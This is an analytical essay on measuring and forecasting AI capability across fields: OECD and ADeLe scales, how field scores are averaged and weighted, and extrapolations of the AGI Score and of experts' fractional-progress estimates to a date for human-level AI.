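More evidence can lead to a lower rating. The vision team found three applications at level 4 but rated vision at 3, the highest level at which it considered performance robust. The creativity team had no similar sample of applications and based its 3 on examples such as AlphaZero. If the vision team had also relied on its most impressive examples, it might have given a 4.

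### Why human difficulty is a poor common ruler

Tasks that are easy for people can be very hard for machines, and the reverse. This is a problem for one way of comparing fields, which is to score every task by how hard it is for people. A task that one person in 1,000 can do would then get the same score in any field.

The OECD gives unloading a dishwasher, which most ten-year-olds can do, as a typical task for level 4 of manipulation, two levels above the best robots of November 2024. Planning software was already superhuman at logistics by then. A forecaster who judged tasks by how hard they are for people would have expected robots to unload dishwashers long before software could plan deliveries for a large fleet of lorries.

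*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that human difficulty is still a workable guide. It cites evidence that language models, like people, fail more often on harder additions and anagrams, and METR's finding that AI succeeds less often at tasks that take people longer. This is good evidence that human difficulty can rank tasks of the same kind, but comparing fields requires ranking different kinds of task, such as adding numbers and loading a dishwasher, and the evidence doesn't show that human difficulty can do that.

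### ADeLe: one rule for 18 scales

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, is the most ambitious attempt to measure capability in different fields on common scales. It grades test questions first and AI systems afterwards. Each of its 18 scales describes how much of one thing a question demands, from 0 for none to "5+" for level 5 or above.

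Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as attention, comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover knowledge, with one for everyday knowledge and four for branches of science and scholarship. The last two cover how unusual a question is and its *volume*, which reflects how long a competent person would need to complete it. Both can make a question harder whatever its subject. A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess, so a multiple-choice question with four options gets 75%.

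Scores on the 18 scales might be comparable because all the scales are supposed to follow the same rule. Roughly one person in 10<sup>*l*−1</sup> should be able to answer a question at level *l*. The researchers started with the knowledge scales, where they could compare the levels with education statistics, and then extended the rule to the other scales.

| Level | People who can answer | Level of education, on most knowledge scales |
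|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly everyone | Elementary school |
| 2 | 1 in 10 | Middle school |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | High school |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | Undergraduate |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | Graduate |

The rule is approximate even as defined, because the same paper also defines the levels by how large a group must be to have a 95% chance of including someone who can answer. For level 3 the group is 1,000 people, which implies that about one person in 330 can answer, rather than the one in 100 given by the rule.

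One of the paper's examples doesn't fit the rule. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the person taking the test has to say where Sally will look for it. Most five-year-olds get this right. Yet the paper suggests that the test may be level 4 for understanding other minds, which under the shared rule would put it beyond 999 people in 1,000.

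GPT-4o assigned the levels. The researchers gave it one question and one scale's description at a time and asked it to reason step by step before choosing a whole number, which produced 289,944 ratings. As a check, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900, with three people on each, and discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two or more levels. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

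The check shows that GPT-4o applied the descriptions much as people do. It is not evidence that a level 4 attention question is as hard as a level 4 chemistry question, because it didn't measure how many people could answer either one.

The researchers rejected a single set of descriptions running from 0 to 10 because they thought it would be too hard for people and AI models to apply. To make room for harder questions, they propose a second set, from 5 to 10, which raters would use only for questions already rated 5+. Designers of a 0-to-10 index could do the same so that a rater would never have to choose among more than about six levels at once.

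### From questions to abilities

Once the questions have levels, a system's ability on each scale is the level at which it would answer half the questions correctly. To measure knowledge of natural science, for example, the researchers keep only the questions whose level on that scale is at least as high as on every other scale. They then calculate the system's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, 3,785 questions remained after this filtering, and the curve crossed 50% at level 4.3.

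This is an improvement on comparing percentages from different tests. Llama got 62% of those questions right, but if the test had contained hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, its result would have dropped below 40% while its ability stayed at 4.3. This ability score also doesn't depend on which other AI systems took the test, unlike scores in many statistical indices. In one respect, a 4 means the same on every scale, because the system has even odds of correctly answering a level 4 question that demands no more than level 4 of anything else.

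Calculating abilities already relies on the scales being comparable, though. The method classifies a question as mainly mathematics or mainly chemistry by which of its two levels is higher. If chemistry levels are too high or too low relative to mathematics levels, some questions will be assigned to the wrong field. The method can also attribute a failure to the wrong ability. Suppose a question demands level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in chemistry. A system that is excellent at mathematics but knows no chemistry will fail it, and the failure will lower its mathematics score.

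Scores above 5 are less reliable still. No question is above level 5+, so these scores come from extending the curve beyond the data. The researchers force the curve towards zero success at level 20 and give that assumption half the weight in the fit, so the scores of the strongest systems depend partly on it.

### How well the levels predict success

The researchers also tested whether the levels could predict which questions an AI would get right. For each of 15 language models, they trained a simple program on each question's 18 levels and its guessability. They compared this program with two others that used the question's text, one through a fine-tuned language model and the other through numerical summaries of the words.

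The table shows how often each program predicts a higher chance of success on a question the AI got right than on one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

| What the program had to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned language model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
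| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand levels did best on unfamiliar benchmarks, where prediction was hardest. The word summaries were no better than guessing there, but the levels were still informative. The probabilities predicted from the levels were also more accurate, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on these benchmarks, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

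The results were weaker for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1. Its figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks, while the figure for the less capable GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The researchers think the battery had too few questions hard enough for o1, which got 84% of the battery's questions right. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so predicting their failures would require much harder questions.

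However, good predictions don't show that equal levels mean equal capability. The program that used the levels was a *random forest*, which combines many sequences of yes-or-no questions such as "is the attention level above 3?" The program uses only the order of the levels on each scale, so renumbering them without changing their order would leave its predictions unchanged. It would work just as well if a 4 for attention had nothing in common with a 4 for chemistry.

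Similarly, in the ADeLe Team's experience, the initial list of abilities matters little if one builds a predictive model on top of it. The team considers building such a model more robust than having experts assign levels to AI systems, as the OECD does, though it grants that the OECD's approach is simpler and useful to policymakers.

ADeLe is more clearly useful for checking what a test measures. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks required with those their designers claimed to measure. SciBench, a science test, had the highest validity score, at 40%, and nine benchmarks scored 0%. An index that takes its reasoning score from a test with "reasoning" in its title may therefore be measuring something other than reasoning.

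### Checking the rule against people

Romero and colleagues, who include several of ADeLe's designers, tested the shared rule that the proportion of people who succeed falls tenfold with each level on every scale. They took questions from school tests, aptitude tests and other sources that report how many people answered each one correctly, and had a language model assign the ADeLe levels.

Many of the people who had taken these tests were pupils in particular countries, so they were not typical of the world population. Romero and colleagues therefore gave language models a description of the test-takers and their success rate on each question, and asked the models to estimate the rate for the whole world population. They then compared the estimates with the levels.

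| Scale | Fall in success per level | Implied fall from level 1 to level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for all scales | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Volume | 32-fold | 33,000-fold |
| Attention | 17-fold | 4,900-fold |
| Metacognition | 6.7-fold | 300-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1-fold | 130-fold |
| Comprehension; spatial reasoning | About 1-fold | Almost none |

By these estimates, equal scores can represent very different levels of ability. If an AI scores 4 for both attention and knowledge, its attention score is far more impressive by human standards. For comprehension, questions at higher levels were barely harder for people. Romero and colleagues consider the knowledge scale well calibrated, which seems generous, because the fall per level is fivefold instead of tenfold, and that difference compounds over several levels.

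The exact figures are less reliable than the general finding. Easy questions greatly outnumbered hard ones, and for understanding other minds there were so few hard questions that success appeared to rise with the difficulty level. The language models' estimates are also a weak point. Romero and colleagues tested whether the models could use one group's test results, such as those of women or younger people, to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On a set of short reasoning tests, the predictions were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, the international school test, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true results at between about 0.5 and 0.7. The groups' own unadjusted results correlated more strongly, at about 0.83.

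An index developer could use figures like these to correct the scales, for example by counting each attention level as a larger step than each knowledge level. Scores could then be compared by how many people could do the same, but they still wouldn't show which field needs more research or which is more useful.

### Progress on the ADeLe scales

Twenty-one language models had ADeLe profiles by 2026. The best scores rise almost linearly with release date on most groups of scales, with attention as the main exception. Between mid-2023 and mid-2024, the leading models overtook 13-to-14-year-olds who scored in about the top fifth on TIMSS, in every group of abilities where the data allowed a comparison. The best scores have since passed 5 in all the groups.

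On the volume scale, each step beyond the lowest levels stands for about ten times as much working time, so a straight line on a chart means that the length of the tasks AI can handle is growing exponentially. The other scales have no such unit. By Romero and colleagues' estimates, a level of knowledge represents a fivefold change in how many people succeed and a level of comprehension represents almost no change, so yearly gains that look equal on a chart can represent different amounts of progress. The most recent points are also above 5, where the scores depend on extending the curves.

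ADeLe can't yet compare the coding system with the household robot because its first version covers only text questions and answers, not robots, images or agents that carry out long tasks. The OECD rates robots, but it has no shared rule linking its robot levels to its language levels. For now, a forecaster who wants to compare progress in the two fields would do better to choose one of the three meanings, such as the value of the work each system can do, and estimate it directly.

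## Combining fields into one number

Most readers of an index want a single number, and most designers produce one by averaging the field scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calls the arithmetic mean the default for well-known collections of AI tests such as GLUE and MMLU, despite extensive criticism. The invented index began with scores of 6 for coding and 2 for robotics, which average 4.

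That average of 4 relies on three assumptions. The first two are that steps within a field are equal and that a step in robotics is worth as much as a step in coding. The indices discussed so far establish neither. The third is that strength in one field makes up for weakness in another. An AI with 8 for coding and 0 for robotics would also average 4, even though it could not pick up an unfamiliar cup.

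If the steps may be unequal, an average may not even put two systems in the right order.

| System | Coding | Robotics | Average | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 2.24 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.21 |

B has the higher combined score on the original labels, but A has the higher one if each label is replaced by its square root, which keeps the labels in the same order. Taking square roots shrinks B's lead in coding from 4 to 0.76, but A's lead in robotics only from 3 to 0.82.

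*Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) shows that, among rules that treat all fields alike and never lower the total when a score rises, only those that pick a score by its rank, such as the lowest, highest or median, avoid such reversals. Even these rules avoid them only if every field gets the same new labels. Suppose the robotics team had numbered its descriptions more generously, so that the old 2 was a 6 and the old 5 was an 8. A would then have 5 and 8, and B would have 9 and 6, giving B the higher minimum. Taking the lowest score therefore works without equal steps, as long as a 5 in one field is equivalent to a 5 in another.

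### Equal weights and exchange rates

*A Definition of AGI* weights its ten fields equally "to prioritize breadth" but accepts that other weights could be reasonable. It offers the total score for convenience but warns that the total could mislead. An AI with full marks in nine fields and a zero for long-term memory storage would total 90% despite having a kind of amnesia. The paper therefore recommends publishing each field's score as well as the total.

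Equal weights are easy to check and hard to adjust in favour of a particular model, but they are still a choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the psychological theory behind the fields doesn't supply the weights. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indices that compare countries, explains that the weights in a weighted sum are exchange rates. With equal weights, one more point for speed makes up for one point less for memory storage, however little memory the system has. People who set weights usually think of them as measures of importance instead.

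A sum also assumes that how much a gain in one field offsets a loss in another doesn't depend on the scores in the remaining fields. The OECD doubts this for environmental indices, since several acidifying pollutants together harm plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. It seems doubtful for AI too, since better reasoning is probably worth more to a system that can remember its conclusions.

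In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that equal weighting treats a missing memory like any other weakness. Reynolds would give more weight to abilities that are closely tied to general intelligence in people, or that other abilities depend on. The example weights range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed, and they raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 64% and GPT-4's from 27% to 30%. This is an odd result, because memory storage gets a weight of only 7%, so GPT-5's zero there, its worst failing, lowers its total by seven points instead of ten. If the other nine fields shared the remaining weight equally, memory storage would need a weight of more than 21% to bring GPT-5's total below 50%.

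The division into fields also acts as a set of weights. According to Reynolds, the theory behind the AGI Score treats memory storage and retrieval as one broad ability. Merging the two fields and weighting the resulting nine equally would raise GPT-5's total to 61%. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) proposes weights that allow for overlap between tasks, but these require first measuring how similar the tasks are. Correlation alone isn't enough to establish that. In an OECD example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, but the two may still measure different things.

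### Penalising imbalance

The *generalised mean* lets designers decide how far a strong field can make up for a weak one:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *n* is the number of fields and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the score in field *i*. When the exponent *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lowering *p* makes low scores count for more. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores.

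| Exponent | Usual name | A (5 and 5) | B (9 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 5 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | | 5 | 4.9 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 5 | 4.2 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 5 | 3.3 |
| Towards minus infinity | Lowest score | 5 | 2 |

A overtakes B at an exponent of about 0.6. The row for 0.5 repeats the square-root example, with the result squared at the end. Ranking systems by any generalised mean gives the same order as relabelling their scores and taking an ordinary average. Someone who wants to penalise imbalance and someone who thinks the upper steps of the scale are smaller could therefore do the same calculation. The ratings don't show which exponent is right.

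*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) averages the results for all exponents from −1 to 1 instead of picking one. The calculation uses the first published AGI Score, in which GPT-5 had 58%.

| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 | 0% | 0% |
| **Average from −1 to 1** | **7%** | **24%** |

GPT-5 falls to 24% mainly because of its zero for long-term memory storage. A single zero makes a whole product zero, and negative exponents would require dividing by zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. With a value that small, the negative exponents add less than one point to GPT-5's 24%, even though they make up half the range.

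The millionth that replaces a zero is an assumed value. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores organisations on how efficiently they use AI, replaces zeros with a billionth. Recalculating GPT-5's result shows how much the choice matters.

| Value used instead of zero | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|
| A hundredth of full marks | 39% | 36% |
| A millionth | 16% | 24% |
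| A billionth | 8% | 23% |

A ten-point field can't distinguish between these values, because all of them round to 0.

The rules of the memory test matter even more. If graders let GPT-5 keep notes, it might earn five points, which would raise Fourati's measure from 24% to 58%. Even three points, the gain Fourati simulates for a possible successor, would raise the measure to about 55%. A forecaster who followed this measure could mistake one new feature for a large advance in general ability.

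The result also depends on how finely designers divide the fields. When Fourati applies the geometric mean to the separate skills within reasoning, GPT-5's score there drops from 70% to 19% because it got a zero for adapting to feedback, a skill worth one of the field's ten points. Fourati concludes that the published field scores are probably inflated. But dividing any field into more skills will make it look worse by this method, because there are more chances of a zero.

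Fourati supports the 24% figure by noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of hard visual puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because the puzzles' designers could have raised those results by including easier puzzles.

The choice of mean sometimes matters much less. *ATLAS* (2026), which tests how well language models handle long texts, combines three scores for each of 26 models. Switching from the harmonic mean to the arithmetic or geometric mean moved no model by more than three places in the ranking, presumably because few of the models had very uneven scores. The totals can still change a lot. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54 (*ATLAS* gives 50.6, which doesn't match its own formula). That difference matters to a forecaster who wants to know how close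 AI is to 100%, though it may not matter to someone choosing the best model.

One clear advantage of penalising imbalance is that it gives developers a reason to work on weak fields. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* shows that the quickest way to top a ranking based on an ordinary average is to train for whichever tests offer the largest gains. Under a geometric mean, the largest gains tend to come from raising the lowest scores. The OECD compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one that scores 6 on everything. Both average 6, but adding a point to one of the low scores raises the first country's geometric mean by 19%, while adding a point to any score raises the second's by only 4%.

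### Is AI only as good as its weakest field?

*A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. Taken literally, this would make the total equal to the lowest field's score. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0, and the total would not reflect GPT-5's gains in mathematics, reasoning and hearing. Fourati considers this rule impractical because the total changes only when the weakest field improves.

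A more basic problem is that a weakness limits a system only in work that needs the missing ability, and only if nothing else supplies it. Translating a letter doesn't require long-term memory, and notes may be enough for jobs that do. Another AI system can also supply the missing ability. Suppose one system scores 9 for coding and 2 for vision, and another scores 3 and 8. Their lowest scores are 2 and 3. But if the first writes the code and sends every image to the second, the pair may work almost as well as a single system that scores 9 and 8, though the second may leave out a detail that the first needs.

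Tools can also hide a weakness that causes trouble later. Reynolds suggests testing a system with its tools, then with damaged tools, then with none. If its performance drops by less than 20 percentage points each time, the tools probably extend an ability the system already has. If it loses more than 30 points when the tools are merely damaged, they were probably making up for a missing ability. In Reynolds's invented example, one system's recall falls from 80% to 45% to 20% as its context window shrinks. Another's falls only from 80% to 70% to 65% as its search database is damaged and then removed.

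Testing a system without its tools is a good way to find out what it can do alone and how badly it will fail if a tool breaks. But this test can be too strict for forecasting what work AI will do. A very short-sighted person would fail a driving test without glasses, but we still say that person can drive. The forecast should depend on whether the tools will be available and reliable.

The weakest-link rule makes most sense for one job at a time. A forecaster can list the level the job requires in each relevant field, assuming the usual tools, and check whether the system reaches all of them. This works on ordinal scales, and a 5 in one field doesn't have to be equivalent to a 5 in another, because each field has its own requirement.

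### Comparing profiles without an average

GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in seven of the AGI Score's fields and the same in the other three, so its total is higher under any set of positive weights. Renumbering each field's scale separately doesn't change this, as long as higher scores stay higher.

The size of the lead depends on the weights. If each field's weight can vary from 5% to 20%, GPT-5's total ranges from 41% to about 76%, and its lead over GPT-4 ranges from about 16 to 46 points. Reynolds recommends publishing a range across weightings next to the equal-weighted total. This seems sensible, since it takes little extra work and shows readers how much the total depends on the weights.

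One can also count the fields in which a system has reached a given level. GPT-5 scored at least 5 points in five fields, compared with two for GPT-4. With a cut-off of 4 points, the counts are eight for GPT-5 and four for GPT-4. Counting doesn't require the steps on each scale to be equal, but it treats a 9 and a 5 alike, and the cut-off should mean something similar in every field. The proposal by Burnell and colleagues does this by using the human median as the cut-off in all ten of their faculties.

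Another option is to count each field as a vote for the system that scores higher in it. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies voting theory to AI tests in this way. Voting uses only the order of the scores, but the results can form a cycle with no winner. Suppose system X scores 3, 2 and 1 in three fields, Y scores 1, 3 and 2, and Z scores 2, 1 and 3. Y beats X in two fields, Z beats Y in two, and X beats Z in two.

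Competing models rarely differ as clearly as GPT-4 and GPT-5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 led the company's combined index by three points in April 2026, although it came second to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on three of the tests. When one system leads in most fields but not all, it helps to calculate which weights would reverse the order. Fourati reproduces Google's results for four models from 2025 on 17 tests. Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all of them. It also beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every test except SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test on which Gemini scored 76.2% and Claude 77.2%. If the other 16 tests were weighted equally, the coding test would need more than 94% of the total weight for Claude to have the higher average.

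## Extrapolating scores to a date

A forecaster who has an index's totals for two dates can draw a line through them and extend it to the maximum score. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has an AGI Score of 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 57%, a gain of 30 points in 29 months. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would bring the score to 100% in January 2029.

This calculation treats every point as the same amount of progress, which the ratings don't establish. Replacing each score with its square root or its square would keep the scores in the same order and fit the graders' findings just as well.

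| Labels | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Top | Gain in 29 months | Still to gain | Line reaches the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square roots | 5.20 | 7.55 | 10 | 2.35 | 2.45 | February 2028 |
| Original | 27 | 57 | 100 | 30 | 43 | January 2029 |
| Squares | 729 | 3,249 | 10,000 | 2,520 | 6,751 | January 2032 |

The models and the ratings are the same in every row, yet the dates span four years. For any relabelling *f*, the number of months from August 2025 until the line reaches the top is

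$$t = 29 \times \frac{f(100)-f(57)}{f(57)-f(27)}$$

Since *f* only has to keep the labels in order, the fraction can take any positive value, and for any date after August 2025 there is a relabelling that produces it. Cubing the labels, for example, gives mid-2037. Squaring is a plausible choice, since it bends a 0-to-10 scale about as much as people do when they answer a life-satisfaction question.

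Two scores aren't enough to choose between the rows, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly. A third score would help separate them, but how much depends on the date of the model scored.

| Labels | Score the line implies for May 2024 | Score the line implies for December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Square roots | 41% | 78% |
| Original | 42% | 74% |
| Squares | 45% | 68% |

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, halfway between the two graded models, but grading it now would hardly help test the three lines. They are only four points apart at that date, and a model's score can change by four points depending only on whether it meets the pass mark for made-up facts. A model from late 2026 would be a better test, but *A Definition of AGI* grades only two models.

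With only two scores, an error in either also changes the date directly. Using the first published total for GPT-5, 58%, moves the original line's arrival from January 2029 to November 2028. If graders had let GPT-5 keep notes and it had earned 62%, the line would arrive in March 2028. Leaving out vision and hearing for both models moves the arrival to mid-2029. These grading choices are all defensible, and they spread the date over more than a year even without any relabeling.

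### Ten lines instead of one

Extrapolating the total score also means assuming that AI will keep gaining about one point a month in one field or another. Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from mathematics, reading and writing, where it now has full marks and can gain no more, and its scores in three other fields did not rise.

Khoja and Hiscott avoid this problem by judging how large an advance would close each gap. They use three sizes of advance: ordinary research and engineering, breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and shifts as large as the pretrained transformer, the design behind today's language models. The table compares their judgements with a straight-line extrapolation for each field.

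| Field | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Field's own line reaches 10 | Advance needed, according to Khoja and Hiscott |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Already there | None |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Already there | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | August 2026 | Ordinary research |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | March 2027 | Ordinary research |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | January 2028 | Not discussed |
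| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | March 2029 | Ordinary research |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | November 2032 | Ordinary research |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Never | Ordinary research |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Never | Ordinary research |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Never | A breakthrough |

If every field followed its own line, the total would be about 74% in January 2029, when the single line reaches 100%. It would never pass 77%, because the three fields whose scores did not change are together 23 points short of their maximum. The forecast therefore depends on whether one adds up the twenty field scores before or after drawing the lines.

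Neither is a good forecast. A field that showed no gain between two models may have improved too little to reach another pass mark, and Khoja and Hiscott give evidence of improvement that the scores don't reflect. For example, Anthropic's models were already making up far fewer facts than GPT-5, which suggests that the retrieval gap can close.

Khoja and Hiscott make a similar case for the other gaps. They think the missing points for reasoning mostly reflect poor visual perception, because an engineer who enlarged some visual puzzles without changing their logic found that models did much worse on them. They suspect that sound lags because the largest companies have given it low priority. They call long-term memory storage, also known as *continual learning*, the gap with the most uncertain timing. They are optimistic about it because companies are putting substantial resources into it and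 because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described ideas close to existing methods that might work. This is weaker support than they offer for the other gaps, and this gap alone is worth ten points.

Speaking only for himself, Khoja used this analysis in October 2025 to estimate a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. If no such model has appeared by the end of 2028, his estimates imply a 60% chance that one will appear in the next two years.

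The original line crosses 95% in August 2028, four months before Khoja's even-odds date. The agreement is mostly luck, since the line assumes that scores rise at a constant rate, while Khoja assumes that researchers will solve a problem on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. The square-root line crosses 95% in November 2027 and the squared line in February 2031. Khoja's forecast has the advantage that it includes a measure of uncertainty and depends on something people can observe, which is whether continual learning arrives.

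In a later comment on the same essay, Khoja wrote that the latest models made him "more confident" in the forecast, but he didn't change either probability. If he had learned that progress was faster than expected, he would normally have raised the 50%, so he may only have meant that he trusted the estimate more. He also restated the threshold as 95% or more, while the essay's threshold was "above 95%". A model that earned every point except the five memory points that notes can't supply would score exactly 95%. It would meet the restated threshold, but not the original one, without learning anything permanently.

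Newer models allow a partial check. GPT-5 had scored at most about 18% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 85%, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*. This fits Khoja's view that ordinary research would solve visual reasoning. The same article reports that GPT-5.5 was more likely to give wrong answers confidently, so time alone had not closed that gap. Continual learning is still a research problem, and Google Research's *The sleep framework* proposes a new way for language models to retain what they learn.

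Even a correct forecast of when AI will score 100% on the scale in *A Definition of AGI* would not show when jobs will be automated. The scale measures mental abilities, not the know-how that employers pay for, and the paper warns that its score does not directly predict automation.

### How far have you come in twenty years?

Long before the AGI Score existed, forecasters were using estimates of the fraction of progress made toward human-level AI to predict when it would arrive. The economist Robin Hanson, who had been an AI researcher in the 1980s and early 1990s, returned to a conference on probability in AI in 2012. In *AI Progress Estimate* (Hanson, 2012), he guessed that the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from where it stood twenty years earlier to human ability, without noticeably speeding up. A few colleagues there roughly agreed. He concluded that at that rate, human-level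 AI was at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

Over the next five years he asked about a dozen more experts the question and added their answers to the post. He asked each to judge their field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas where progress happened to be fast. The last column of the table extrapolates each answer in a straight line.

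| Expert | Field | Year | Covered in 20 years | Implied date of human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | 2013 | Less than 1% | After 3993 |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Past human level before the 20 years began | Already reached |
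| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | 2196 |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | 2017 | Less than 0.5% | After 5997 |

The dates vary so much because the method divides by a small and very rough number. An expert unsure whether to answer 5% or 10% is choosing between 380 more years and 180. Cardie and Kautz judged language three years apart, and their answers differ by a century.

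AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts, used the answers to calculate a median date of 2392 in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI). The grant-maker Open Philanthropy objected to the sample, which consisted of people Hanson "happened to ask". But AI Impacts had already included his question in a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, as one of three ways of asking about human-level AI. Respondents to that survey judged progress since they started working in the field, rather than over a fixed twenty years.

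| Whose answers | Number of people | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 38 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the field | 69 | 2044 |

Extrapolating from more experienced researchers' answers seems to give a date more than a century later, but the difference can arise even if every researcher describes the same history accurately. Suppose a field covers 10% of the way to human level in fifteen years and another 20% in the next five. A researcher who worked through all twenty years reports 30%, which implies 47 more years at the same rate. A newcomer who arrived for the last five saw the field cover 20 of the 90 points that remained when they started, which implies about 18 more. Straight-line extrapolation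 ignores acceleration, which two-thirds of the researchers in the 2016 survey reported in their area.

Hanson's experts mostly reported no acceleration, yet surveys that asked directly for a date got answers thirty or forty years away. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Katja Grace (2015) listed possible reasons for the conflict. One is that people may use one scale to judge how far a field has come and another to judge whether it is speeding up. For instance, they may regard steady doubling as steady progress. Suppose a capability doubles every two years and has to grow from 1 unit to 1,024. After 14 years it stands at 128, about an eighth of the way. A straight line through those two points would reach the target in another 99 years, but at its doubling rate the capability will reach it in six.

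The 2392 date was hard to believe even at the time. Computing power had grown enormously over the twenty years behind the estimate, and continuing "at past rates" would mean nearly four more centuries of such growth. It is difficult to see why computers that powerful would only just match people.

The answers for language have already proved wrong. In 2016, Kautz's answer implied that language was 180 years from human level, but in 2025 GPT-5 earned full marks on the AGI Score's tests of reading and writing at the level of a well-educated adult. Those tests may not cover everything Kautz had in mind, but they are unlikely to miss 170 years of work. The 2016 survey did better because most of its respondents had seen only the recent, faster years. Its date of 2056 also matched the median answer of the people who were asked directly.

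### One person's countdown

Hanson asked many people once, whereas Alan Thompson, an AI consultant, has rated AI many times by himself. Thompson's (2020–2026) *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* is a public log of AI milestones, with a percentage beside many of them. At 100%, a machine would perform as well as an average person, including at physical tasks. Three lower scores have rough anchors. Around 50%, AI is truthful and grounded in fact. Around 60%, a language model controls a body that moves and handles objects by itself. Around 80%, a robot can walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, a test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed.

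The percentages at the end of each year show how the countdown has moved.

| Date | Countdown | Points gained | Share of the remaining distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 39% | | |
| End of 2023 | 64% | 25 | 41% |
| End of 2024 | 88% | 24 | 67% |
| End of 2025 | 96% | 8 | 67% |
| July 2026 | 98% | 2 | 50% |

The gains have shrunk from 25 points a year to 2 points in seven months. But the pace has barely changed since the start of 2024 when measured as a share of the remaining distance to 100%, because covering half of that distance in seven months is about the same as covering two-thirds in a year. If the rater's scores continue at this pace, they will approach 100% without reaching it, and will round to 100% in about November 2027. A straight line through the scores for the end of 2025 and July 2026 reaches 100% in early 2027.

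Thompson's score has little room to rise near its maximum, so its slower rise after 2024 doesn't show that AI progress slowed. In May 2022 he added eight points for Gato, a Google DeepMind system that could chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. In July 2026, with only three points left, he added one for Gemini Robotics 2, a far more capable system that controls whole humanoid robots and can tie knots.

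The anchors didn't prevent this, partly because the percentage could pass them for unrelated reasons. The anchors at 60% and 80% both describe robots, but Thompson moved the countdown past 60% for a language model's result on a knowledge test, and past 80% for OpenAI's o1, which reasons in text. On the knowledge test, the model scored 90%, where Thompson puts average people at 34.5%. He added five points for that result, although a machine that only has to match an average person had nothing left to gain on the test. This left fewer points for later progress in robotics.

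Several of Thompson's readers extrapolated the log in 2023.

| Extrapolated in | Method | Date for 100% | Countdown when that date came |
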